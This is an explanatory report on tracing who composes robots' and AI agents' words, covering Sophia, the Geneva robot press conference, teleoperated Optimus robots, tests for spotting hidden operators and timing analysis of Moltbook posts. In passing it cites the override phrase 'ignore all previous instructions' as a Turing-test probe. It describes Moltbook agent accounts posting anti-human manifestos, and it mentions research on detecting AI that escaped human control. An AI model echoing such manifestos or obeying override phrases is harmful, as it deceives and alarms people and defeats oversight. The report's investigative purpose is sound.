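The chatbot could have produced the reply by filling in a template, a sentence with a gap in it. For example, the program might have had a rule for answering any request with "Okay, I will" followed by whatever the person had asked for. Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's writers, told Riccio that speech recognition gave the robot a line of lowercase text without punctuation, and that longer sentences caused trouble. Hanson's words would then have arrived as a single string containing both "destroy humans" and "please", which looks much like a request.

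The template explanation is conjecture. Goertzel confirms that Sophia used templates in general, but no source confirms that one produced this reply, and Brown was describing the system as it stood in 2018. Hanson or a colleague may have written the exchange beforehand. "Please say no" is a good set-up for a punchline, and Riccio reports that scripts covered 90 per cent of Sophia's events at first. But "okay" is a strange answer to a question beginning "Do you want to", and a rule that treated the question as a request would explain it. Such a rule would have produced the same reply whatever action the question named. The clip alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

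For some of Sophia's other appearances, the source of the words is clear. When the robot took part in a commencement at the Rhode Island School of Design (RISD), Riccio wrote a conversation between it and the school's president, Rosanne Somerson, and rehearsed them both. The audience may not have realized that Somerson's lines were scripted too. In the script, the robot asks when it can start as a student at "Riz Dee", apparently spelled that way so that the synthetic voice would pronounce the name correctly, and Somerson replies that there is an application process.

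Riccio puts the fee for an appearance at $30,000 to $50,000, and he describes a team of writers producing material for each event to keep the money coming in. The writers reused old scripts many times, so even a documented line may have had several authors.

Hanson Robotics now acknowledges that it uses both scripts and AI for Sophia's words. In an FAQ with a 2023 copyright date, the company says that Sophia sometimes runs "fully autonomously" and at other times is "written by a team of writers, as a character". For a prepared speech, the robot combines scripted dialogue with AI "moderated by a robot technician". An operator usually travels with it. The company maintains that most of Sophia's conversations with people are autonomous, which could be true of later years even if most of the early ones were scripted.

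From this, a viewer can learn what methods the company uses, but not which of them produced a given line. Some of the company's other answers also call for caution. For example, it says that Sophia knows when to use the right facial expression "without being programmed". But Riccio prints a few samples of Bina48's dialogue in which a writer had inserted codes for yawns, nods and raised eyebrows, and he says Sophia's character was built on the chatbots and gesture databases of earlier robots.

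Goertzel explained the modes to Business Insider in response to criticism from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. In January 2018, LeCun had reacted to the outlet's latest interview with Sophia by calling it "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and accusing the journalists of complicity in a scam. The Daily Dot reported that he later described Sophia as a puppet with "zero understanding of what it says".

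Goertzel replied that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human intelligence. He described it as hardware that ran different programs on different occasions, such as a "sophisticated chatbot" for journalists and a script for a speech at the United Nations. He added that nothing at Facebook or Google was general intelligence either, and that most people wanted to relate to Sophia as a character even after hearing that it did not understand them.

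The two men were partly arguing about different things. LeCun mainly objected that people took the machine to be intelligent, and Goertzel conceded that it had no human-level intelligence. "Puppet" is a good description of where the words came from in the scripted appearances. It fits the chatbot less well, because a program chose the lines, even though people had written most of them. "Wizard of Oz", as researchers use the term, would require a hidden person to choose Sophia's words live. Goertzel didn't describe that, although a technician who "moderates" a speech might come close, depending on what the technician does.

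LeCun had the stronger argument about publicity. As Business Insider pointed out, Goertzel's modest account came from the company whose founder had called Sophia "basically alive". Riccio quotes Hanson defending Sophia as "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". Hanson Robotics' *Sophia* similarly presents the robot as both a research platform and "a human-crafted science fiction character". A spokesperson told Quartz's *How smart is the first robot citizen* that Sophia was not just code or hardware but the whole "entity and concept". If so, a line that Riccio typed in the office is as much Sophia's as one that the chatbot picked. That is a reasonable way to treat a character in a play, but it means that statements attributed to Sophia are nearly useless as evidence about a machine.

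### The robots' press conference in Geneva

Sophia was also among the nine robots that took questions from reporters in Geneva on 7 July 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, hosted the event. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* describes it as the first at which robots met journalists for "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers". But an Associated Press report carried by KSAT noted that the organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers.

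Both statements could be accurate. Reporters may have asked whatever they liked, while some of the robots picked their answers from lines that people had written long before. But ITU called both the questions and the answers "unscripted". It had not built the nine robots, which came from several makers, so its description is weak evidence about what was running inside them.

According to the Associated Press, the organisers told reporters to speak slowly and clearly, and to blame any delay on the internet connection and not on the robots. Speaking clearly would have been pointless if every answer had been a recording, so the first instruction suggests that at least some of the robots were turning live speech into text. The warning about delays suggests that some of the work was done remotely, by a computer or, less probably, by a person.

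ITU printed one exchange that is better evidence than its adjectives. A questioner asked a robot when its big moment would come, and when it would "hit the mainstream". The robot replied that it was constantly evolving and added, "As for hitting, don't worry, I am a friendly robot." The reassurance was a response to the word "hit" in the question, which the robot seems to have taken literally. Someone preparing answers in advance would have been unlikely to include that misunderstanding, but a program working from the questioner's words could easily make it. This is not conclusive, because a person might have made the same remark as a joke, and ITU does not name the robot or its software.

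The source of Ameca's answer to the question about rebellion is the best documented among the Geneva answers, because the robot's creator, Will Jackson, later said that GPT-3 had generated the words. Ameca praised Jackson, who was sitting beside it, and said that it did not know why anyone would expect it to rebel and that it was happy with its situation. The model's standing instructions are unknown. If the operator had told the robot to be polite at a United Nations event, it would probably have said much the same thing, whatever the model would otherwise have produced.

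Jackson said his company had programmed the apparent eye-roll to cover the model's delay. This is plausible, because other makers do the same. Riccio writes that when one of Hanson's robots is "thinking", programmed movements of the head and face keep up an illusion of thought and feeling. The viewers who saw exasperation had inferred a mood from a movement a designer programmed to fill the wait and a sentence the model generated.

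Grace, a robot in a nurse's uniform, told reporters that it would assist people and "will not be replacing any existing jobs", The Korea Times reported. Goertzel, one of its makers, asked whether it was sure, and it said that it was. This confirmation adds very little, because the question had an obvious answer whether Grace was using stored lines or a language model. Hanson had asked Sophia a similar kind of question, but Grace, unlike Sophia, gave the answer Goertzel seemed to want.

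### Optimus in 2024 and a White House speech in 2026

At Tesla's event in October 2024, the remote employees whom The Star's insiders described supplied the Optimus robots' words in many of the conversations with guests. Robot researchers call people in this role "wizards".

Disclosure was patchy. Some guests could learn of the human help during the event from the robot they talked to, but viewers of Elon Musk's webcast could not, and a fuller account came later from anonymous sources. It is still unknown how many of the conversations were conducted remotely, whether any of the robots could talk without help, and what Tesla had told its employees to say or avoid.

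The evidence about the Figure 03 humanoid's speech at the White House in March 2026 is weaker. Newser described the speech as scripted, which fits the reported lines, since none of them depended on what anyone in the room had just said. But a language model could still have drafted them, as one did for the robot Ai-Da's appearance before the House of Lords.

The table gives the best reading of each case. "Unknown" means that the public accounts described above do not settle the point.

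| Case | Composition | Steering | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip K. Dick android, 2005 | Program retrieving and joining Dick's own words, plus lines by human writers | Choice of Dick's texts; visitors' questions | Visitors heard it live; the team could cut off babble |
| Philip K. Dick android, "people zoo", 2011 | Unknown; a human-written line is likeliest | A question about robots taking over; the Dick persona | Edited television programme; discarded answers unknown |
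| Sophia, "OK, I will destroy humans", 2016 | Unknown; a filled-in template or a prepared joke | A leading question from its maker | Edited news clip; other takes unknown |
| Sophia at the Rhode Island School of Design | Riccio, for both the robot and the president | The occasion and the character's backstory | Earlier drafts unknown |
| Ameca on rebellion, Geneva, 2023 | GPT-3, according to its maker; people programmed the eye movement | A leading question; standing instructions unknown | Reporters heard it live; the United Nations' video left it out |
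| Grace on jobs, Geneva, 2023 | Unknown | Its maker's follow-up question; other instructions unknown | Reporters heard it live; later coverage was selective |
| The "friendly robot" reply, Geneva, 2023 | Unknown; probably a program responding to the question | The word "hit" in the question | ITU chose to print this exchange |
| Optimus robots, 2024 | Remote employees, in many conversations | Guests' questions; Tesla's instructions unknown | Guests heard them live; choice of circulating clips unknown |
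| Figure 03 at the White House, 2026 | Unknown; probably human writers | The occasion; instructions to the writers unknown | Unknown |

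## Testing a live demonstration

People watching a clip often cannot tell where a remark came from because they cannot question the machine. A reporter or visitor in the room can ask a few well-chosen questions, which will normally expose a script. Telling a hidden person from a language model is much harder, and most of the clues people use no longer work.

### What to ask the presenters

A visitor should ask whether anyone can type, choose, edit, approve or block what the machine says today, and what that person can see and hear. This is better than asking "Is it autonomous?", because a presenter can truthfully say yes about a robot that walks by itself while an employee in another building speaks for it. The visitor should then ask which program composes the words, what instructions it has for this event, and whether anyone has given the team questions in advance.

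It also helps to know what the machine can sense. A robot whose camera is off cannot name the colour of somebody's scarf, and a visitor who doesn't know this may take the failure as a sign that the robot's answers are scripted.

Any request that the team keep time-stamped logs has to come before the demonstration, because many systems do not produce them by default. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* reviewed 14 papers on wizard systems and found only two whose records could reproduce the timing of events. One of those two teams could not properly synchronise its recordings. A presenter who says afterwards that no usable log exists may therefore be telling the truth.

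The other request is to run the machine for a few minutes with no network connection. That includes local Wi-Fi, which the wizard in the cookie experiment by Lebrun and colleagues used to reach the robot. If the machine still answers new questions, a remote wizard is very unlikely and a model is probably running on a computer nearby. If it stops answering, the visitor has learned little, since many language models run in distant data centres.

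### What to ask the machine

The table gives five tests in a sensible order, with the result to expect from each source of words.

| Test | Script or stored replies | Wizard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unannounced question | An unrelated or evasive line | A relevant answer | A relevant answer |
| A fact known only in the room | Failure, barring luck | Correct, if the wizard can see or hear it | Correct, if the robot's sensors pass it on |
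| The same question repeated, then reworded | The same words again | New words after a pause, or the same prepared line | New words, quickly |
| An interruption with a correction | The speech continues, or stops and loses the thread | An adjusted reply, if the controls allow it | An adjusted reply, if the software listens while it talks |
| A request to argue the opposite view | Failure, unless the writers foresaw it | Possible, but often slow or brief | Fluent and long, unless its instructions forbid it |

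The unannounced question must be one that nobody would think to prepare for, such as which chair in the room would be hardest to sell. "Will robots take over the world?" doesn't qualify, because anyone scripting a robot would prepare an answer to it. A sensible reply to an unexpected question makes a recording very unlikely, but either a hidden human operator or a model could have composed it.

To test the robot with a fact known only in the room, a visitor can write a number on a card and show it to the robot's camera, out of sight of nearby staff. A wizard (a hidden human operator) watching through that camera can still see the number, so this is another test that can reveal a script but can't rule out a wizard.

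Asking the same question again is more useful for telling a wizard from a model. A model generates its words anew and can rephrase an answer at once, while a wizard has to compose and type a new version. The test can fail because a wizard may have several versions ready, or because the model's temperature may be set so low that it nearly repeats itself.

A visitor can make the test harder for a hidden operator by asking for a lot of new text, such as twelve objections to the first answer in alphabetical order. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) allowed 0.3 seconds per character to imitate human operators' typing. At that speed, a 200-character reply takes a minute. An operator who speaks through the robot avoids typing but would still struggle to improvise the list. The test fails if the operator is using a chatbot, because a model then writes the words and the operator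 selects them.

Interrupting a robot gives less clear results. A robot that talks over its visitor could be playing a script, but it could also have a model that does not process speech while it is talking, or a wizard with a limited control panel. In the review of wizard systems, only two of the 14 clearly allowed the wizard to cancel or change an action already under way, and in one system unexpected interjections slowed the wizard down. A robot that stops when interrupted may still be playing a recording, because a simple sound detector can halt one. A better test is whether the robot's next sentence takes account of a correction such as "No, I meant the other door."

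Asking a robot to argue the opposite view is a better test of how easily it can be steered than of who composed its words. If it has just promised not to replace nurses and then argues fluently for replacing them, the promise was one of many speeches it could have given. A refusal is harder to interpret because it may come from the model's training, its system prompt or a hidden operator's instructions.

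Unusual questions may also help. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges exchange text messages with a person and a program at the same time and decide which was the person. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used stock tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". They did worst with questions about the weather or human experiences. Few judges tried the unusual approaches, and those who did may have been better judges. Unusual questions are best left until last because they may end the interview.

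### What to record and request afterwards

The visitor should film continuously on their own device, with a shot wide enough to include the staff, and keep the questions that failed as well as those that worked. It also helps to measure the time from the end of the question to the robot's first sound, and the time to the first word that depends on the question. The two can differ a good deal, for example when the robot starts with a filler phrase. *Crowd of Oz*, which describes a robot that remote workers operate together, suggests covering the workers' delay with phrases such as "that is an interesting question, let me think about it".

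Afterwards, the visitor should ask for:

- the speech-recognition transcript, with its mistakes left in;
- everything the model received, including the system prompt, and the model's version and settings;
- time-stamped outputs, and a log of any wizard's clicks and typing;
- uncut video from the presenters' own cameras.

The visitor's recording can be used to check the logs. If a log shows that the robot's sentence existed before the visitor asked the question, someone had prepared it. If a model composed the reply, the log should contain the visitor's question and show that the output was produced during the pause before the robot spoke. Wizard systems can keep equally good records. The prototype in *Achieving Interaction Fluidity* logs the time of each of the wizard's mouse clicks and can replay the session.

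### Response delay

The delays of wizards and models now overlap, so a pause does not reliably show which is behind the machine, though people often treat it as a sign. The robot itself need not add much to a wizard's delay. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking*, less than a second passed between the operator's button press and the robot's movement.

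Measurements for language models come from several kinds of system. *LLM-Storyteller* describes a robot that makes up stories with children, and *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) describes one that talks with groups. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports timings for models that direct a humanoid robot. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* compares a model with a novice human coach doing the same job in typed text.

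| Source of the reply | Setting | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard, depending on equipment | Furhat robot (Miniota and colleagues) | Averages of 2.3–6.7 s |
| Human coach typing | Health coaching | Median 38 s; middle half of replies 18–76 s |
| Language model | Health coaching | Median 4.8 s; middle half of replies 4.3–5.4 s |
| Language model | Storytelling robot | 1.1 s on average; range 0.6–2.2 s |
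| Language model | Group conversation | 1.35 s on average; up to 4.9 s |
| Three commercial language models | Humanoid taking commands | Medians of 4.4–5.9 s |
| Small model on a local computer | Humanoid taking commands | Median 1.3 s |

The storytelling robot converted speech into text, composed a reply and converted the reply into speech. Newer models that take in and produce sound directly skip those conversions, so they should be at least as fast.

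A pause of two to seven seconds is therefore almost useless as evidence. A long, original and relevant reply that begins within a second still points towards a model, and half a minute of silence suggests that a person is typing. But a model can also take that long. One model directing the humanoid had to reprocess the whole session at every turn. Its median delay was 48 seconds, rising from about 18 seconds early in the session to 85 late on.

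Presenters can also lengthen or shorten the delay. Jones and Bergen, and Hriscu and colleagues, slowed their models' messages to make them seem more human. *Crowd of Oz* proposes speeding up human operators by offering them suitable replies as they type.

### Other clues

A speech-recognition error shows that software transcribed something, but not who or what composed the reply. A hidden human operator may be working from the same faulty transcript that a model would receive. Transcription errors can also occur in the reply. In a pilot for the experiment by Hriscu and colleagues, operators spoke their answers and software transcribed them for the robot's synthetic voice, but the team abandoned this method because of transcription errors.

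Other mistakes are no more reliable as evidence of autonomy, because human operators make them too, some on purpose. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) asked 20 people whether a person had been controlling the robot they worked with. Thirteen guessed that it was autonomous, citing fumbled handovers that they thought a human would have avoided.

Listeners can still often tell people from machines when they hear the speaker's own voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of recorded conversations from 397 people for *Human or Machine?*. Listeners judged nine speech systems to be human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, and real speakers 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The systems spoke with a mechanical rhythm, rarely said "um", and praised people too much. However, these were 2025 systems, and the researchers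 had evened out the pauses and discarded many human conversations with interruptions.

This clue is usually missing in a robot, which speaks a wizard's typed words in the same synthetic voice as a model's. The wording may not help either, since the human operators in the experiment by Hriscu and colleagues were more formal than the model, perhaps because they were following instructions.

Cuts in a video can hide delays, failed attempts and staff. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that 1X launched Neo, a $20,000 home robot, in late 2025 with videos in which people controlled it remotely for large parts. The article also describes a video by the journalist Joanna Stern that showed a five-minute attempt to load three items into a dishwasher. An uncut shot is better evidence of a robot's speed and reliability, but a hidden person could still be controlling the robot.

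The presence or absence of a technician doesn't show whether someone is controlling the robot's words. A technician nearby may only be there to catch the robot if it falls, and an operator could be controlling the words from outside the room.

### How well people can tell

Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested directly whether people can tell human control from machine control, using button presses instead of speech. Pairs of participants did a shared button-pressing task with iCub, a humanoid robot, beside them. Either a program timed the robot's presses or the other member of the pair controlled them from another room. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which the programmed robot moved after a fixed delay.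 Ciardo and colleagues instead varied its reaction times over a human range, though not in a fully human pattern.

Participants recognised human control more often than they would have by guessing. When the program was in control, they were right only about 50 per cent of the time, Inverse reported. A designer can program irregular timing, so it is not a reliable sign of a person.

In a test of conversation by Hriscu and colleagues, 34 people asked a robot about a fictional university building and decided whether to hand it a package. The language model GPT-4o-mini composed the replies for half of them, and a human operator typed the replies for the others. Participants got 71 of 136 judgments right, or 52 per cent.

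Participants were strongly biased toward answering "AI", which this average does not show. They gave that answer about three-quarters of the time, and were wrong in 50 of the 68 judgments about a human operator but only 15 of the 68 about the model. They gave slowness as a reason for choosing "AI" 70 times and for choosing "human" 20 times. The effective sample is smaller than the number of judgments because each person judged the same operator four times.

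*Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 50 people watched eight clips of a humanoid robot controlled by a human or an AI. A cloned voice made the two sound alike. On a scale from −10 for AI to 10 for human, the average ratings for the two conditions differed by only 0.34 points. Viewers took rigid timing, repeated movements and mismatched gestures as signs of AI. The test was hard because the clips lasted only 5 to 40 seconds and viewers couldn't ask questions.

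The largest study, *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026), covers robots' actions on video rather than their speech. It surveyed 9,341 people in six countries using videos whose origin the researchers knew. People who saw no explanatory text judged correctly whether a human was remotely controlling the robot 52.4 per cent of the time. They identified 64.7 per cent of the remotely controlled robots, but also wrongly suspected human control in 55.4 per cent of the videos without it. They were somewhat better at telling real footage from computer-generated images, with 62 per cent right.

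Hriscu and colleagues' participants thus saw too many machines, and Nakajima's saw too many hidden people. General suspicion is no substitute for a test.

Jones and Bergen's results for text are even less encouraging. Across 1,023 games of up to five minutes, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to act as an introverted young person who used slang. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36 per cent. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program, 23 per cent of the time, so they were not simply guessing. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, judges chose GPT-5 with the same persona 59 per cent of the time.

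These results show that a model can pass for a person in writing, but a demonstration is different because a wizard usually wants to pass for a machine, while the people in Jones and Bergen's games wanted judges to recognise them as human. Results also depend on the setting and the instructions. In the short group chats used in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people generally spotted the AI agents, though some agents passed as human.

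The body that delivers the words can also mislead people. In *A truly human interface*, people talked with someone whose words came from a chatbot. When that person spoke the words face to face, 22 of 28 participants thought the person was only imitating a chatbot, compared with 11 of 30 who received the words as text. Seeing a human face made people more likely to think the words came from a human. A robot's face may well make people more likely to think the words came from a machine, which would help a wizard stay hidden.

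### Combining the results

Since no single test settles the matter, a visitor needs a way to combine several. The likelihood ratio does this. It measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each explanation H after an observation E:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{\sum_{H'}P(H')\,P(E\mid H')}$$

The updated probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the probability of the observation under that explanation, divided by the total of these products so that the results add up to 1.

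Suppose a visitor initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to a script and 0.25 each to a wizard and a model. The robot correctly answers a question about something in the room. Later, when the visitor repeats a question, it quickly gives a reworded answer. The inputs below are illustrative.

| | Script | Wizard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a correct reply about the room | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
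| Updated probability | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a fast, reworded reply | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Final probability | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

For the reply about the room, the products are 0.010, 0.225 and 0.175, which add up to 0.410. Dividing each by 0.410 gives the updated probabilities. The reply is 45 times as probable with a wizard as with a script, but only about 1.3 times as probable with a wizard as with a model, so it almost rules out a script but barely helps distinguish a wizard from a model. If the robot had answered wrongly, the probability of a script would have risen to 0.83.

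The fast, reworded reply is seven times as probable with a model as with a wizard, so it provides most of the evidence for telling them apart. That ratio depends on the wizard being slow. If the wizard has several prepared versions of each answer, the probability of such a reply might be 0.60 instead of 0.10. The final probabilities then become 0.52 for a wizard and 0.47 for a model, so the visitor again can't tell which one is replying.

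The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent once the explanation is fixed. If a wizard is in control, for example, success on the room question must not change the chance of a fast reply to the repeated question. Asking the same kind of question again would break this assumption, because a wizard with prepared rewordings who passes once will probably pass five times. The visitor therefore cannot multiply by seven each time. A better follow-up is a request that prepared answers cannot cover, such as the twelve objections in alphabetical order.

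## Tracing what online agents post

Someone who finds an alarming post by an AI agent usually cannot question the agent, so they have to rely on records of when the account posted, what else it posted and whatever its operator has published. Researchers and reporters had to do this twice in early 2026, first when thousands of agents seemed to be plotting and preaching on a social network for AI agents, and again when a single agent attacked a software developer by name.

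### Moltbook and its hostile posts

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model wake on a schedule, keep notes and use online accounts. Within days, accounts had discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. An account named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called for the "total deletion" of human influence. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,966 comments on the post. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

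On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change the site's database without logging in. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million agents but had about 17,000 human owners on record, or 88 agents for each owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple loop. A person could also post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, and the site did not check whether a model had written the text. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli, who concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

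The ratio of agents to owners does not show that people wrote the posts, since one owner could register a thousand agents without writing any of their posts. The open database is a bigger problem for tracing a particular post. Strangers could rewrite any post until the site blocked this access at 00:44 UTC on 1 February, and Wiz changed one as a test. The database also exposed the agents' access keys, which let strangers post under any agent's name. So the name on a post from Moltbook's first days is weak evidence even of which account it came from.

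Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, checked several of the most popular screenshots attributed to the site. He traced them to people's marketing accounts or found that the posts they showed did not exist.

### Li's timing method

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to distinguish agents that ran unattended from agents that people were prompting. Li relied on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", the schedule on which an agent wakes, reads the site and decides whether to post, which Li says happens every four hours or more. Owners can also prompt their agents at any moment, so Li expected the gaps between posts to be even for unattended agents and uneven for prompted ones.

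Li took every account with at least five posts and listed the gaps between them, dropping gaps of less than a second as duplicates. Comments did not count, because an agent may comment whenever another account mentions it. The next step was to measure how uneven the gaps were, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CoV}=\frac{s}{\bar g},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar g)^2}$$

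Here the g<sub>i</sub> are the n gaps and ḡ is their mean. Suppose an agent leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and the coefficient is 0.02. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 15.4 hours. Its mean is also 4.0 hours, but its standard deviation is 6.58, which gives a coefficient of 1.65. Dividing by the mean lets us compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

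Li read a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, a value above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and anything in between as ambiguous. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3 per cent fell below 0.5, 54.8 per cent above 1.0 and 29.9 per cent in between.

The last figure is a share of accounts, not of posts, and it leaves out the 82 per cent of accounts that posted fewer than five times. Li's paper also gives 36.9 per cent for what looks like the same thing, but that number comes from an earlier analysis, which covered ten days instead of fourteen and included the 7,807 accounts with three or more posts. Short histories lower the coefficient. Three posts leave only two gaps, and by the formula above two gaps cannot give a value over 1, however uneven they are. Li also found that some accounts that looked regular over ten days looked less regular over fourteen.

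### The shutdown test

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or prompted, so the main check on the method came from a shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's access key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were running the irregular accounts, since those people would have noticed the restart and reconnected first.

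The result has another explanation, because every owner had to restore the key by hand, even if the agent otherwise ran on its own. An agent's quick return therefore suggests an attentive owner, who may or may not have been telling it what to post.

The outage could also have made regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours and reconnects as soon as the site is back. If its record has twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44, its coefficient is 1.44, well inside Li's "human" range. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the outage. If that gap stayed in, many of the first accounts to return would have counted as irregular because they had posted both before and after the outage.

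Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that scheduled agents came back before their owners re-engaged, the reverse of the finding above. Li dates the outage from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours, but the paper's introduction says it began on 1 February, which would make it about 44. The site should have been down on 2 February with either start date, yet Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts that day. Li states that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. The shutdown test is therefore too uncertain to validate the method.

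### Where six viral themes began

Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines. For each one, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing them, and checked the timing of the account behind it. Li then compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. If the first account had a coefficient above 1.0, or the theme's share of posts fell by more than half, Li classed the theme as probably started by people.

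| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably people |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably people |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's instructions |
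| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the themes began with a clearly regular account, which Li treats as the study's most important result for the public. The result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the accounts that began a theme had enough posts to classify, and regular accounts were scarce. Four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would include no regular one about half the time (0.847<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.51).

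The falls after the restart are also weak evidence of human authors. Li traces the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share "something you helped your human with today". Yet its use fell almost fourfold, a larger drop than in three of the themes that Li attributes to people. Themes may have faded because the participants changed or the novelty wore off.

Keywords are also a crude way to find an origin. Li's list for hostility includes the phrase "humans are", so a post calling humans wonderful would match. Li describes the first post on consciousness as being about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it was too sophisticated for an untrained system and suggested careful human writing, but any current language model could produce one like it.

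An agent called Dominus probably wrote it. Dominus's post "Error Correction is Everywhere" appears in Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*. Lewis, a philosopher, studied a public archive of 290,251 Moltbook posts and 1.8 million comments with precise timestamps. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, too fast for anyone to have typed it. If this is the same agent, the account that Li's method flags as human was at least partly automated. Its owner could still have told it to write about consciousness.

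Li's evidence about the hostile posts is suggestive at best. People may well have prompted many of them, since doing so was easy and attracted attention, but the timing of the first account was ambiguous by Li's own cut-offs.

### What timing can show

Regular timing is good evidence of a scheduler but not of who chose the content, because an owner can schedule a finished text or instruct an agent to denounce humanity every four hours. In Li's study, for example, four accounts produced 32 per cent of all the comments in the first round of data, and when two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li took this precision as a sign that one person was running a script.

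Irregular timing is even harder to interpret. If an account posts at purely random moments, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts equals their mean, so the coefficient is 1, where Li's "human" range begins. An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule but posts only sometimes also has uneven gaps. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, the coefficient over a long record is √(1 − p). The values below are calculated from simple patterns in which no one prompts the agent.

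| Pattern | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Posts every time it wakes | 0 |
| Posts three times out of four | 0.50 |
| Posts half the time | 0.71 |
| Posts one time in ten | 0.95 |
| Posts at purely random moments | 1.00 |
| Posts every half-hour, on a computer that is off for about twelve hours a night | 2.40 |

An agent would therefore have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to fall into Li's autonomous class. Few agents may have done so. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) quotes a Moltbook instruction that told agents to check the site every 30 minutes, not every four hours. The site changed its instructions several times, so both intervals may have applied at some point. An agent that wakes 48 times a day and posts five times would score about 0.95 if it decided independently at each wake-up whether to post, and any interruption could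 push the score above 1.

Lewis makes the same objection and lists other causes of uneven timing: mentions by other accounts, limits on how often an agent may post, a laptop shutting down, or an owner running out of paid usage. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether posting is automated, while irregular timing is only a hint. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European working hours, which they took as indirect evidence that owners were running most agents interactively. Unattended agents on home computers would produce the same peaks if the computers were off at night.

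Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of a 40-day period, and classed 99 as irregular. Yet the typical gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They worked in rapid bursts and then went quiet. This shows that a fully automated agent can have a high coefficient. It does not directly refute Li, who left comments out partly to avoid such bursts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used a lower cut-off of 0.7.

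Li's other signs of human involvement don't validate the method. In the first round of analysis, posts from irregular accounts scored somewhat higher on signs such as promotional language and an overdone AI persona, but in the longer data set Li found no significant association between these signs and the timing classes. Li interprets this as two separate kinds of human influence. That is possible, but it leaves the timing classes without support from the content.

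Later researchers have used timing more cautiously. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's coefficient but treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior". For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The researchers rate round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace as low-value evidence because it is easy to imitate.

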